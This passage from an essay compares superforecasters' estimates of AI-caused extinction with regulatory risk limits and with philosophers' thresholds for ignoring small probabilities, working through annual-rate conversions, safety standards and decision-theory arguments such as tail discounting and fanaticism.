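LEAP's superforecasters no longer expect slower AI progress than the experts do. In the spring survey, their median date for AGI, assuming it arrives before 2100, was 2047, three years earlier than the experts'. They expected AI to complete, with 80 percent success, software tasks that take a human expert eight hours by 2028, while the experts said 2030. The superforecasters predicted that at the end of 2026, the longest task AI could complete at that success rate would take a human 3.5 hours. During the survey, METR added a result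 of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

The superforecasters also raised their estimates of AI's importance more than the experts did. In 2025 and again in 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where credit cards count as 7, electricity as 8 and the rise of humans as 10. The superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89, and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06. The superforecasters were also more pessimistic about smaller disasters, giving a 70 percent chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage in a single event by 2050, compared with the experts' 62 percent.

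These may not be the same people who took part in the XPT. Still, anyone who defends a very low estimate by saying that superforecasters expect AI to develop slowly is citing a view that superforecasters seem to have abandoned.

### Newer estimates of extinction

None of this provides a newer estimate of the event that the superforecasters put at 0.38 percent. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), which includes data from March 2026, still uses that figure for their view in its table of illustrative scenarios.

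In 2023, the forecasting company Good Judgment ran another exercise with superforecasters, on Joseph Carlsmith's chain of conditions for an AI catastrophe. *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2023) describes how they reviewed his report and estimated the probability of its premises. They also forecast when AGI would arrive and, separately, how likely out-of-control AGI was to cause an existential catastrophe. Asking forecasters to estimate both the steps and the conclusion is a useful check on such chains. Good Judgment also published individual reviews, which show where forecasters rejected the argument. But existential catastrophe is a wider category than extinction, and the exercise predates the progress that surprised XPT participants.

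*The Economics of p(doom)* reports that Metaculus users' mean estimate for human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 was 5 percent in March 2026, with AI contributing about 3 percentage points. Anyone can forecast on Metaculus, and a few very high answers can pull up a mean, so this doesn't show that superforecasters would now say 3 percent. Still, it makes it harder to argue that other forecasters have come to see the 2022 estimate as far too high.

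The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) combines weekly forecasts from several leading AI models, each of which searches the web and gives reasons for its forecast. Harford reports that the combined forecasts put the chance of AI killing roughly a billion people below 0.5 percent by 2030 and below 5 percent by 2050. For a catastrophe from any cause by 2050, the combined forecast is 8.5 percent, more than twice the XPT superforecasters' 3.85 percent.

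The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) says the best models now approach superforecasters' accuracy, but that record comes from questions whose answers are known. AIRO's models can also have access to what people have already written about these risks, including FRI's surveys. If the models produce similar numbers, that is weak evidence that the numbers are right.

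## Comparison with risk limits used in public safety

The second premise of the argument from low estimates is that the superforecasters' figure is above any reasonable threshold for neglecting a risk. An obvious first test is to compare it with the thresholds that safety regulators have spent decades setting for factories, reactors and aircraft. Most of these are annual probabilities, while the XPT asked about deadlines 8, 28 and 78 years away, so the forecasts must first be converted to annual probabilities.

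### From a deadline to a yearly rate

The simplest conversion divides the probability by the number of years. For extinction by 2100, this gives

0.38 percent ÷ 78 = 0.0049 percent a year, or about 1 in 20,500.

A constant yearly risk *r* compounds, so its exact value satisfies (1 − *r*)⁷⁸ = 1 − 0.0038. For probabilities this small, the simple method gives almost the same answer. The table uses the simple method for all the superforecasters' medians.

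| Deadline | Extinction | Extinction, per year | Catastrophe | Catastrophe, per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 8 million | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 80,000 |
| 2050 | 1 in 3,300 | 1 in 93,000 | 1 in 137 | 1 in 3,800 |
| 2100 | 1 in 263 | 1 in 20,500 | 1 in 47 | 1 in 3,700 |

These are averages, and the superforecasters did not expect the risk to stay level. Dividing the increase between successive forecasts by the number of years between them gives a yearly extinction risk of 1 in 67,000 from 2030 to 2050 and 1 in 14,000 from 2050 to 2100. For catastrophe, the yearly risks are 1 in 2,800 and 1 in 3,600. Taken literally, the medians imply that the yearly chance of catastrophe is highest before the middle of the century, while the chance of extinction keeps rising.

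### Limits on the risk to one person

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) regulates workplace safety in Britain. Its *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) sorts risks into three regions. A yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 is unacceptable when it is imposed on members of the public for society's benefit. For workers, the limit is 1 in 1,000. A yearly risk below 1 in a million is "broadly acceptable". Risks in between are tolerable if they bring benefits and the people responsible keep them as low as reasonably practicable. HSE calls these numbers guidelines, to be read with common sense.

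Extinction would kill practically everyone, so a person's yearly risk of dying in it is about the same as the yearly risk that it happens. That risk, 1 in 20,500, is half the UK's upper limit for the public and 49 times the lower boundary. It is also close to British construction workers' risk of being killed at work in 1999–2000, which was 1 in 21,438.

Smaller catastrophes add to the danger. The superforecasters' medians leave 1.75 percent for catastrophes by 2100 that stop short of extinction, and each of those would kill at least a tenth of humanity. A person's average yearly risk is then at least

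(0.38 + 0.1 × 1.75) ÷ 78 = 0.0071 percent, or about 1 in 14,000.

If these catastrophes killed a quarter of humanity on average, the risk would be about 1 in 9,500 a year, slightly over the UK limit.

Other regulators use different units. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites the US Federal Aviation Administration's limit of one in a billion per flight-hour for failures that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and landing safely. At that limit, an aircraft that flew continuously for a year would have about a 1 in 114,000 chance of such a failure.

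*Upper bounds on tolerable risk*, a LessWrong post that collects official limits from many fields, gives two more American examples. For exposure to air pollutants, the Environmental Protection Agency uses a lifetime cancer risk of 1 in a million for the general public and 1 in 10,000 for people living near the source. Spread over a 70-year life, 1 in a million is 1 in 70 million a year. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's goal is for a reactor to add less than 0.1 percent to the corresponding background risk, such as the risk of death from cancer. HSE puts the background risk of death from all causes at about 1 in 100 a year, averaged over a lifetime. Even 0.1 percent of that much larger risk would be only 1 in 100,000 a year.

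The next table divides the superforecasters' yearly extinction estimates by each limit. A number above 1 means that the estimate exceeds the limit.

| Limit | Per year | 2100 estimate | 2050 estimate | 2030 estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK, unacceptable for the public | 1 in 10,000 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| US reactors, measured against all deaths | 1 in 100,000 | 5 | 1.1 | 0.01 |
| US aircraft, flying continuously | 1 in 114,000 | 6 | 1.2 | 0.01 |
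| UK, broadly acceptable | 1 in 1 million | 49 | 11 | 0.1 |
| US cancer risk for the general public | 1 in 70 million | 3,400 | 750 | 9 |

The estimate for 2100 exceeds every limit except the most permissive, and the estimate for 2030 exceeds only the strictest. A one-in-a-million risk of extinction between 2022 and 2030 exposes a person to as much risk in eight years as the cancer limit permits over a lifetime.

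### One in a million and the choice of deadline

In *Most small probabilities aren't Pascalian*, Gregory Lewis also uses a threshold of one in a million. He argues that nobody should worry about Pascal's mugging at or above this level, because people routinely guard against risks that small and regard it as ordinary prudence. He doesn't argue that smaller risks are acceptable.

Lewis's main example is engine failure on airliners. He estimates that a jet engine fails about once in 400,000 flight-hours, and that fewer than one flight in a million crashes fatally as a result. Pilots still rehearse for engine failure in simulators and plan for it before each take-off. Voters in large elections act on a similarly small chance of deciding the result, and astronomers look for planet-killing asteroids that arrive perhaps once in 100 million years or less often. Lewis grants that some of these efforts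 may not be worthwhile, but the reason would be their costs and benefits, not that they are cases of Pascal's mugging.

Lewis's threshold has no fixed unit of time. He estimates that crossing a road once without looking carries about an 8 in a million risk of serious injury, and that doing it every day for a year raises the risk to about 0.3 percent. He recognizes that a person could divide a danger into pieces small enough to dismiss and so ignore a much larger total risk. He therefore suggests asking whether the risk reaches one in a million under at least one reasonable way of dividing it.

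The superforecasters' estimates for 2050 and 2100 easily pass this test, and their estimate for 2030, exactly one in a million over eight years, barely passes. Expressed as a daily average, even the 2100 estimate is 1 in 7.5 million.

Sceptics can fairly point out that the superforecasters' estimates imply an average risk for the years up to 2030 that a British regulator would call broadly acceptable. Anyone who uses 0.38 percent as a floor therefore needs a reason to count risks that fall mostly after 2050.

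According to *Upper bounds on tolerable risk*, the US standard for highway bridges aims at a failure probability equivalent to about 1 in 4,300 over a 75-year service life. That period is nearly as long as the XPT's longest horizon, so the two can be compared without converting to yearly rates. The superforecasters' estimate of 1 in 263 is about 16 times as high. Engineers plan for the whole life of a bridge because a bad design is hard to correct once it is built. Someone who thinks AI precautions will take decades to develop, or that early mistakes will be hard to undo, should also use the longer period, though shorter periods are reasonable for someone who expects people to fix dangerous AI systems easily as they arise.

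The floor could be lower and still exceed the boundary of one in a million a year. The alternative estimates of 0.12 and 0.088 percent come to 1 in 65,000 and 1 in 89,000 a year. The yearly rate would drop below the boundary only if the 2100 estimate fell below 0.0078 percent, or 1 in 12,800. A floor of 1 in 10,000 by 2100 would still give a yearly rate slightly above it.

### Stricter limits for larger accidents

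Regulators often demand lower probabilities for accidents that kill many people at once. HSE proposes that an accident killing 50 or more people at a major industrial site should count as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. The figure comes from a study of the industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames, where ministers judged the risk, after improvements, to be just tolerable.

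One way to extend the rule is to keep the expected number of deaths constant, so that an accident killing ten times as many people must be ten times less likely. Fifty deaths at 1 in 5,000 a year come to an expected 0.01 deaths a year. For eight billion deaths, the limit is therefore

0.01 ÷ 8,000,000,000 = 1.25 × 10⁻¹², or 1 in 800 billion a year.

The superforecasters' yearly estimate for 2100 is about 39 million times this limit. Their estimate for 2030 is 100,000 times the limit, so the risk exceeds it with either deadline.

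But this extension takes the rule far beyond its purpose. HSE applies the rule directly only to risks from major industrial installations and warns that it may not suit a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium. The calculation applies it to an accident 160 million times as deadly as the one in the rule, and to a worldwide technology rather than a single site. The extended limit is also far below the superforecasters' estimate for extinction from natural causes by 2100, which comes to about 1 in 1.8 million a year, or 440,000 times the limit. The calculation shows that a consistent regulator would be much stricter about extinction than about one person's death, but not how much stricter.

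### Limits for world-ending risks

A few scientists have proposed limits for extinction itself. Before the first atomic bomb test, physicists at Los Alamos considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. In 1959, the writer Pearl Buck reported that the physicist Arthur Compton had said that he would have stopped the test if the chance of global catastrophe had been above three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower.

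In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, the physicist Adrian Kent (2003) doubts that any meaningful calculation could have produced Compton's figure of three in a million. The Los Alamos report argued that a runaway reaction was physically unreasonable and gave no probability. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, told Kent through an intermediary that Compton had probably made the figure up and that it was far too large. But Compton never corrected the account, so Kent infers that he did regard three in a million as roughly the highest acceptable risk for a wartime project he thought vital. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38 percent is about 1,300 times that limit, and their estimate for 2030 is a third of it.

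Kent mainly discusses a particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York. Some people feared that it might create "killer strangelets", hypothetical particles that would turn ordinary matter into more strangelets until they had consumed the Earth. Two groups of physicists reasoned that cosmic rays cause similar collisions in space, and used the survival of the Moon and stars to calculate upper bounds on the risk. One group's main bound was 1 in 50 million over the collider's ten-year life. The other group's bounds depended on its assumptions. In its first draft, that group described a bound of about 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error", but it withdrew such reassurances after Kent objected.

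Kent multiplies each bound by the world's population, then about six billion. Even a bound of 1 in 50 million gives 120 expected deaths, and he thinks no government would approve an experiment that was certain to kill 120 people. The leader of a panel at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, called this multiplication absurd. Kent replies that people and societies are normally risk-averse, so a small chance of killing everyone is at least as bad as the certain loss of the expected number. By the same method, with a population of eight billion, a 0.38 percent risk gives about 30 million expected deaths, and a one-in-a-million risk gives 8,000.

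Kent then derives a limit from British policy on radioactive waste, which did not accept a yearly risk above one in a million of an accident that might kill about five people. Scaling this up to the world's population gives a limit of about 10⁻¹⁵ a year. Counting the 10¹⁷ people who might live during the Earth's remaining billion years lowers it to 10⁻²². Extrapolations this long depend heavily on their starting point. The 10⁻¹⁵ limit is about a thousand times stricter than the one from Canvey Island, although both start from British safety policy and count only people now alive.

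People at Brookhaven and CERN discussed a much looser standard, the "asteroid test", which accepts an artificial extinction risk if it is smaller than the risk from asteroids. Kent puts the asteroid risk at around one in a billion a year. He is unconvinced by the test, because one danger doesn't justify adding another that people could avoid. He observes that everybody alive will die of something within about 120 years, but that this would not excuse an industry that killed 10,000 people a year.

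The computer scientist Stuart Russell proposes a similar standard for AI. He testified in December 2025 for the lawsuit between Elon Musk and Sam Altman, and PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI* quotes him as saying that humanity would accept an extinction risk "closer to 1 in 100 million per year", comparable to the risk from asteroids and other natural dangers. The superforecasters' yearly estimates are 4,900 times this limit for 2100 and 12 times for 2030.

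The superforecasters' own estimates of natural extinction risk set a more lenient limit for AI risk. In the table that Hadshar reproduces, they put the probability of human extinction from natural causes at 0.0004 percent by 2030, 0.0014 percent by 2050 and 0.0043 percent by 2100. They considered AI only a quarter as likely as nature to wipe out humanity by 2030, but 21 times as likely by 2050 and 88 times as likely by 2100.

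### Proposals for frontier AI

No comparable limit governs AI companies. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 developers promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable. They have mostly published capability thresholds, which describe what a model can do. OpenAI's "High" level for cyber risk, for example, covers a model that automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets from start to finish. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* points out that such thresholds use capability as a stand-in for risk and do not specify the likelihood or severity of harm. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) adds that phrases like "meaningful uplift", which refers to help with making biological weapons, are too vague to enforce consistently.

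GovAI's *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* considers direct limits on risk more principled but harder to use. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, try to make such limits workable for human misuse of AI. For each type of attack, they multiply the number of attempts per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the harm done by a success. They then subtract the harm expected without AI. If 1,000 attempts a year without AI each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing 100 people, the expected toll would be 10 deaths a year. An AI system that doubled the success rate would add another 10.

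The proposal gives provisional numbers for cyberattacks, based on input values chosen for illustration. It describes the evidence on biological weapons as too thin to support any number. For AI that automates AI research, which could make loss of control more likely, it recommends tracking the speed of progress and does not estimate harm. It therefore sets no limit on the probability of extinction.

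Anterola and colleagues also describe new laws in California and New York that require companies to mitigate catastrophic risks. The laws define these as risks that materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of damage. Britain's rule for industrial accidents also uses a threshold of 50 people, but the definition in the new laws doesn't include a probability limit like the British one of 1 in 5,000 a year.

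### Can a safety limit apply to a forecast?

Narayanan and Kapoor's objection that the forecasts are guesses also applies to this comparison, because engineers can calculate failure rates from tested parts and safety inspectors have accident records.

Despite this difference, regulators also rely on judgement. No manufacturer can test a new design for a billion flight-hours, which is 114,000 years of continuous flying. Where evidence is lacking, HSE wants decisions to rest on the best available scientific advice. It also wants stricter precautions as uncertainty grows, particularly if the harm would be irreversible or affect future generations. For AI, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests using subjective probabilities where experts cannot agree on the likelihood of harm.

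When regulators estimate a risk at one in a million, the figure is usually an upper bound, according to teaching material from the Open University. The true risk is probably lower and could be zero. The superforecasters' median is a middle estimate, so comparing it with a limit meant for upper bounds makes AI look safer than a like-for-like comparison would. A cautious regulator might look at the quarter of superforecasters who answered 1 percent or more. Their estimates come to at least 1 in 7,800 a year, above the UK's limit for the public. However, disagreement among forecasters is only a rough guide to how uncertain the risk is, and another quarter gave answers close to zero.

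Someone who rejects all these numbers as baseless could still demand proof of safety. Russell argues along these lines that people need confidence that the risk is as low as the natural background, and that nothing the companies' leaders have said provides it. But this argument doesn't depend on the superforecasters' estimate. It also requires an independent reason to take the danger seriously, since nobody can prove that Pascal's mugger lacks magic powers.

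Readers of Lewis's essay also objected to relying on guesses. One argued that even a one-in-a-trillion chance deserves attention if it comes from a good model of asteroid impacts, while a made-up number could be wrong by many orders of magnitude. Lewis agreed that the weakness of the evidence matters, but he preferred to account for it by adjusting the estimate. In his view, someone who finds the case for AI risk outlandish should lower her estimate, perhaps by a factor of ten or a hundred, and act on the result. Dividing the 2100 estimate by ten leaves a yearly risk of about 1 in 205,000, which is still above the UK's lower boundary, but dividing it by a hundred puts the risk below that boundary.

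Benefits also complicate the comparison. HSE notes that electricity carries an annual risk of death of around one in a million but saves many more lives than it takes. AI could do the same. A yearly extinction risk of 1 in 20,500 is about 0.5 percent of the background risk of death, so if AI led to medical advances that cut ordinary deaths by slightly more than that, the average person could be safer overall. This calculation leaves out future generations and whatever makes everyone dying at once worse than the same number of separate deaths. Kent accepts that benefits can justify a risk but adds that they cannot make it negligible. The British scheme draws the same distinction, since it permits a risk of 1 in 20,500 a year only if somebody works to reduce it.

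HSE expects companies to take any reasonably practicable precaution, even against risks below one in a million a year. Inspectors usually stop demanding further precautions below this lower boundary, but HSE does not treat those risks as zero.

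## Comparison with philosophers' thresholds for ignoring small probabilities

Some mathematicians and philosophers go further than HSE and would treat sufficiently small probabilities as zero. In *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, Kosonen (2022) calls the simplest version of this naive discounting. A person chooses a threshold, assumes that nothing less likely will happen, and maximises expected value over the rest. With a threshold of one in a billion, she can refuse Pascal's mugger however much he offers.

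The idea comes from a gambling puzzle that Nicolaus Bernoulli posed in 1713, now known as the St. Petersburg paradox. In the standard version, Peter tosses a coin until it lands heads. He pays Paul one ducat if that happens on the first toss, two if it happens on the second, four on the third, and so on. Each possible ending adds half a ducat to the game's expected value:

1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 2 + 1/8 × 4 + … = 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/2 + …

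In the St. Petersburg game, Paul's expected winnings are infinite, so he should apparently pay any price to play. The mathematician Gabriel Cramer thought that nobody sensible would pay even 20 ducats. Bernoulli answered that Paul should ignore the very unlikely wins.

### Where to draw the line

Neugebauer's *Moral Impossibility in the Petersburg Paradox* recounts how Bernoulli inferred the probability a man ignores from the price he refuses to pay. If a man won't pay 20 ducats to play, Bernoulli reasoned, he must think he has no chance of winning more than 20. Prizes above 20 ducats have a combined probability of 1 in 32, so he ignores a chance of that size, and the game is worth 2.5 ducats to him. Bernoulli admitted that he couldn't fix the limit exactly, since it would be odd to dismiss a chance of 1 in 100 but not one of 1 in 99. His uncle James Bernoulli had wanted magistrates to settle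 whether a judge needs 99 percent certainty or 99.9 percent, which would let courts ignore a doubt of 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox*, the French naturalist Buffon observed that a healthy man of 56 doesn't worry about dying in the next 24 hours, although mortality tables put the odds against it at only 10,189 to 1. Buffon concluded that people may disregard probabilities of 1 in 10,000 or less. An obvious objection is that people might be wrong to ignore such a risk.

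Condorcet reasoned similarly but arrived at a threshold of 1 in 144,768. Kosonen explains that this was the difference between a 47-year-old man's chance of dying within a day and a 37-year-old's, which nobody worries about. Émile Borel's example was a monkey producing the Bible by hitting typewriter keys at random, which is so improbable that it hardly helps to locate the threshold.

Among living philosophers, Bradley Monton suggests a threshold of 1 in 2 quadrillion, though he thinks people may reasonably choose different ones. His threshold is only five times the chance of 1 in 10 quadrillion that Pascal gave the mugger. If Pascal had put the chance at 1 in a quadrillion, it would have been above Monton's threshold, and he would still have handed over his wallet.

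The table shows the superforecasters' estimate divided by each threshold, first as a total for 2022 to 2100 and then as the daily average of 1 in 7.5 million. A number below 1 means someone using that threshold would ignore the risk.

| Author | Threshold | 0.38 percent by 2100 | Daily average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nicolaus Bernoulli | 1 in 32 | 0.12 | 0.000004 |
| James Bernoulli | 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000 | 0.38 or 3.8 | 0.00001 or 0.0001 |
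| Buffon | 1 in 10,000 | 38 | 0.001 |
| Condorcet | 1 in 144,768 | 550 | 0.02 |
| Monton | 1 in 2 quadrillion | 7.6 trillion | 270 million |
| Smith | No fixed number | – | – |

Some proposed thresholds are higher than 0.38 percent. Nicolaus Bernoulli would ignore a probability that small, and so might a judge who followed the looser of his uncle's two standards. In experiments, Neugebauer asked people what they would pay for versions of the coin game with different maximum prizes, and concluded that they neglected outcomes with a probability of 1 in 64 (about 1.6 percent) or less.

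These high thresholds concern prizes in a game and proof in court. They are poor guides to a danger of death, because nobody would ignore a 1 in 32 chance of dying tomorrow. Buffon and Condorcet, who started from the risk of death, chose much lower thresholds.

Decision theorists already let people ignore outcomes with a probability of zero. Nicholas J. J. Smith, the last author in the table, thinks it unreasonable to demand infinite precision in applying that rule. He concludes that, for each decision, people may also ignore outcomes whose probability is within some margin of zero. The margin has to vary between decisions, because someone who used the same one for everything could ignore half a million separate one-in-a-million dangers, which together have about a 39 percent chance of producing at least one disaster.

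Smith's rule permits people to ignore small probabilities but doesn't require them to, so it gives no grounds for saying anyone is wrong to worry about a 0.38 percent chance. To dismiss the figure using the rule, someone would have to argue that 1 in 260 is a reasonable margin of error for a decision about human survival. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a proof by Yoaav Isaacs that the rule, combined with another principle Smith accepts, sometimes leads people to take arbitrarily large risks for arbitrarily small rewards.

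### The problem of dividing events

The last column of the table shows a problem with any fixed threshold. Someone who applied Buffon's rule to each day's risk separately would ignore AI extinction every day until 2100, even if she accepted the superforecasters' estimate.

Someone who applied Buffon's or Condorcet's threshold to each day's risk would ignore road deaths. *Some thoughts on fanaticism*, a forum essay, puts the lifetime risk of dying in a car crash at about 1 in 100. Spread over 78 years, that is 1 in 2.8 million a day, well under both thresholds. Buffon's example also depends on measuring the risk over a single day. At odds of 10,189 to 1 a day, his 56-year-old has about a 3.5 percent chance of dying within a year, and he would be unwise to ignore that when deciding whether to make a will.

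Outcomes, like periods of time, can be divided until each part has a probability below the threshold. Pruss (2022), in *How to discount small probabilities*, describes a lottery that pays a randomly chosen whole number of dollars, with a minimum of minus one. Suppose the maximum is 9,999. The average prize is $4,999 and the worst result is the loss of a dollar, so the lottery is clearly worth playing. But each of the 10,001 possible results has a probability just below 1 in 10,000, so anyone applying Buffon's threshold would have to ignore them all.

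The risk of AI extinction can be divided in the same way. If a forecaster listed a thousand equally likely ways it could happen, each would have a probability of 1 in 263,000. She could then dismiss each one by either Buffon's or Condorcet's standard, although the total would still be 0.38 percent. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, argues that every rule for ignoring improbable possibilities depends in this way on how a person divides them up.

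### Repairs and what they cost

One repair is to count outcomes as the same if they are equally good or bad. All thousand routes to extinction would then count as one outcome, with a probability of 0.38 percent. But few outcomes are exactly equal in value. Extinction in 2090 allows people ten more years than extinction in 2080, so the two would count separately. A forecaster who distinguished individual days would again divide extinction into many outcomes, each with a very small probability.

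Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, suggest a better rule, which they call tail discounting but don't endorse. It works like this:

1. Rank the possible outcomes from worst to best.
2. Set aside an outcome at the bad end if the chance of getting that or something worse is below the threshold. Do the same at the good end, using the chance of getting that or something better.
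3. Compare options by the expected value of what remains, and use the outcomes set aside only to break ties.

In Pruss's lottery, a person with Buffon's threshold would ignore only the lowest and highest results. The average of the rest is still $4,999, so she would play.

The rule also helps in assessing AI risk. Because extinction is at the bad end of the ranking, the rule considers the total chance of extinction or anything worse, whatever the cause. The superforecasters put extinction from all causes at 1 percent. With Buffon's threshold, a person would ignore only the worst 0.01 percent of possible futures, so nearly all of the extinction risk would still count.

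But tail discounting has strange implications near the threshold. If the threshold is 1 in 10,000, a 1 in 9,999 chance of saving one person is better than a 1 in 10,001 chance of saving eight billion. Beckstead and Thomas call theories timid if they permit someone to pass up an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk, and they regard tail discounting as an especially extreme case.

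Kosonen adds that a trader could take money from anyone who follows the rule. Suppose a woman with Buffon's threshold holds a ticket with a 1 in 100 chance of winning $100. If it wins, the trader will offer to swap the $100 for a 1 in 1,000 chance of $10 million. She knows she would accept, because by then the gamble would be worth $10,000 on average. Today, however, her chance of reaching the $10 million is 1 in 100,000, which she ignores, so the swap would turn a ticket worth $1 into one worth nothing. She therefore pays the trader 50 cents to withdraw the offer, though she could have kept the ticket for free by refusing the swap.

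Tail discounting also leaves open whether to measure risk over a day or a century. The essay on fanaticism treats wearing a seatbelt as a policy that reduces a driver's lifetime risk, which is more sensible than deciding trip by trip. By the same reasoning, a government that sets long-lasting rules for AI should consider the risk over decades. But it is hard to know how long a period to consider. A danger of one in a billion a year reaches Buffon's threshold after 100,000 years, so almost any risk would be worth considering under a policy that lasted long enough.

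Risks can also be divided among people. In one of Kosonen's examples, someone fires a gun into the air above a crowd. Everyone enjoys a moment of excitement, and each person's chance of being hit is small enough to ignore, but the bullet will probably hit someone. To condemn the shot, a person who ignores small probabilities must add up the risks across the crowd, and so give up the principle that an option is better if it gives everyone better prospects. This problem doesn't arise for extinction, because a disaster that kills everyone is as likely for each person as for the whole population.

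These problems are reasons to doubt that any threshold is a basic principle of rationality. They are weaker objections to using a threshold as a rule of thumb, because a person who does so can decline to divide a large danger into risks small enough to ignore.

### Views without a threshold

Some philosophers reject thresholds altogether. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a devil who offers someone with one year to live a 99.9 percent chance of ten years instead. She accepts. He then offers a hundred years at 99.9 percent of that probability, and so on. Each trade multiplies the prize by ten and barely reduces the chance of getting it, but after 50,000 trades she has less than one chance in 10²¹ of living beyond tonight.

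Her chance falls to 0.38 percent after about 5,570 trades, and to the level of Pascal's mugger after about 36,800. Stopping anywhere in between would let her take AI risk seriously and still refuse the mugger. But wherever she stops, she turns down a prize ten times as large to avoid losing a thousandth of her chance. If refusing such a trade is never reasonable, and a series of improvements must end in something better than its starting point, she has to make every trade.

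Hayden Wilkinson defends this conclusion under the name fanaticism. For a fanatic, any sure good, however large, is worse than some tiny chance of a sufficiently larger one. Kosonen sets out an argument for fanaticism from three principles that each look plausible. One is that the ranking of two options shouldn't depend on a fixed fact about some distant place that neither option affects. But the other two principles together imply that fanaticism is false. Kosonen considers the debate inconclusive, while Tarsney (2023) argues in *Against Anti-Fanaticism* that nobody can satisfy the intuitions against fanaticism in full generality.

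A fanatic accepts premise 2 automatically because she has no threshold below which she ignores probabilities. But she would also accept it if the superforecasters had said one in a quintillion instead of 0.38 percent, and she has no principled objection to the mugger. Beckstead and Thomas argue that such theories rank any chance of an infinite reward above every finite reward, so AI might not be her first concern. Kosonen remarks that effective altruists who reasoned this way might end up accepting Pascal's original wager and giving a tenth of their income to the local church, mosque or synagogue.

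The other main alternative is to put a limit on how good or bad an outcome can be. Cramer proposed this in 1728. He said that a prize above about 16 million ducats would give him no more pleasure than 16 million would, which made the coin game worth 13 ducats. Standard axioms of decision theory also imply that utility has a limit.

Suppose a person caps the badness of any outcome at the equivalent of 16 billion deaths, twice the present population. The mugger's threat then counts for at most

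10⁻¹⁶ × 16 billion = 0.0000016 deaths,

no matter how many people he claims he will kill. If extinction reaches the cap, a 0.38 percent chance of it counts for about 61 million deaths. She needs no threshold to tell the two cases apart, and the size of the superforecasters' estimate matters a great deal. With a cap, a low probability can no longer be offset by imagining a larger future.

The drawback is that extra lives count for very little when the total value is already near the cap. In an example that Kosonen takes from Beckstead and Thomas, one coin toss gives either many happy lives or one headache, and another gives either vastly more happy lives or two headaches. If both numbers of happy lives are close to the cap, the extra lives may not make up for the extra headache. Beckstead and Thomas also object that the value of helping hundreds of millions of very poor people could depend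 on how much good had already happened in remote galaxies.

### When the evidence is thin

All these comparisons take the 0.38 percent estimate at face value. A critic can reply that a case is Pascalian when it derives a large expected value from almost no evidence, whatever the probability. A lottery ticket with a one-in-a-million chance of winning is not Pascalian in this sense, but a stranger's unsupported claim might be, even for someone who gave it a 1 percent chance of being true. Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint that extinction forecasts are guesses can support this objection.

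Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* draws a related distinction between low objective chances and low credences that reflect uncertainty about how the world is. The superforecasters' figure of 1 in 260 is a credence, since it doesn't describe a known process that causes extinction once in every 260 tries. An argument for ignoring poorly supported credences could therefore apply to it, even if a machine's measured failure rate of 1 in 260 would be far too large to ignore.

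Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, gave the best-known version of the objection in a 2011 essay, *Why We Can't Take Expected Value Estimates Literally (Even When They're Unbiased)*. He argued that people should treat a rough estimate as a noisy measurement and combine it with what they expected beforehand. If the uncertainty in each follows a bell curve, Bayes' rule gives an average of the two, with each weighted by one divided by the square of its typical error.

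Suppose Pascal expects a stranger's offer to be worth nothing, give or take one happy day. The mugger promises *X* days, and Pascal thinks the claim could easily be wrong by its whole amount, so its typical error is also *X*. The adjusted value is

(0 × 1 + *X* × 1/*X*²) ÷ (1 + 1/*X*²) = *X* ÷ (*X*² + 1).

The mugger weakens his case by offering more, because a promise of one day is worth half a day, a promise of ten days is worth about a tenth of a day, and a promise of a thousand days is worth about a thousandth of a day. This result depends on the bell curve, which makes extreme outcomes very improbable from the start. A distribution that gives extreme outcomes more probability might not protect Pascal.

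The same method can adjust a probability if a person works with its logarithm, so that errors are factors and not fixed amounts. Take someone whose own view, before she hears of the tournament, centres on a 1 in 1 million chance of AI extinction by 2100, with a typical error of a factor of ten. If she thinks the superforecasters could easily be wrong by a factor of 100, their estimate gets a quarter of the weight of her own:

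(−6 × 1 − 2.42 × 1/4) ÷ (1 + 1/4) = −5.28, or about 1 in 190,000.

Here −6 and −2.42 are the base-10 logarithms of one in a million and 0.38 percent. The result is the middle of her new range of uncertainty. For an expected-value calculation she needs the average, which is higher because the upper part of the range contributes most to it.

| Typical error of the superforecasters' estimate | Middle of her new range | Average |
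|---|---|---|
| A factor of 3 | 1 in 1,200 | 1 in 740 |
| A factor of 10 | 1 in 16,000 | 1 in 4,300 |
| A factor of 100 | 1 in 190,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| A factor of 1,000 | 1 in 440,000 | 1 in 40,000 |

These inputs are only illustrative, but they show how far the objection can lower her average. If she distrusts the forecasters enough, the average falls below Buffon's threshold. It stays above Condorcet's in every row, and tens of billions of times above Monton's.

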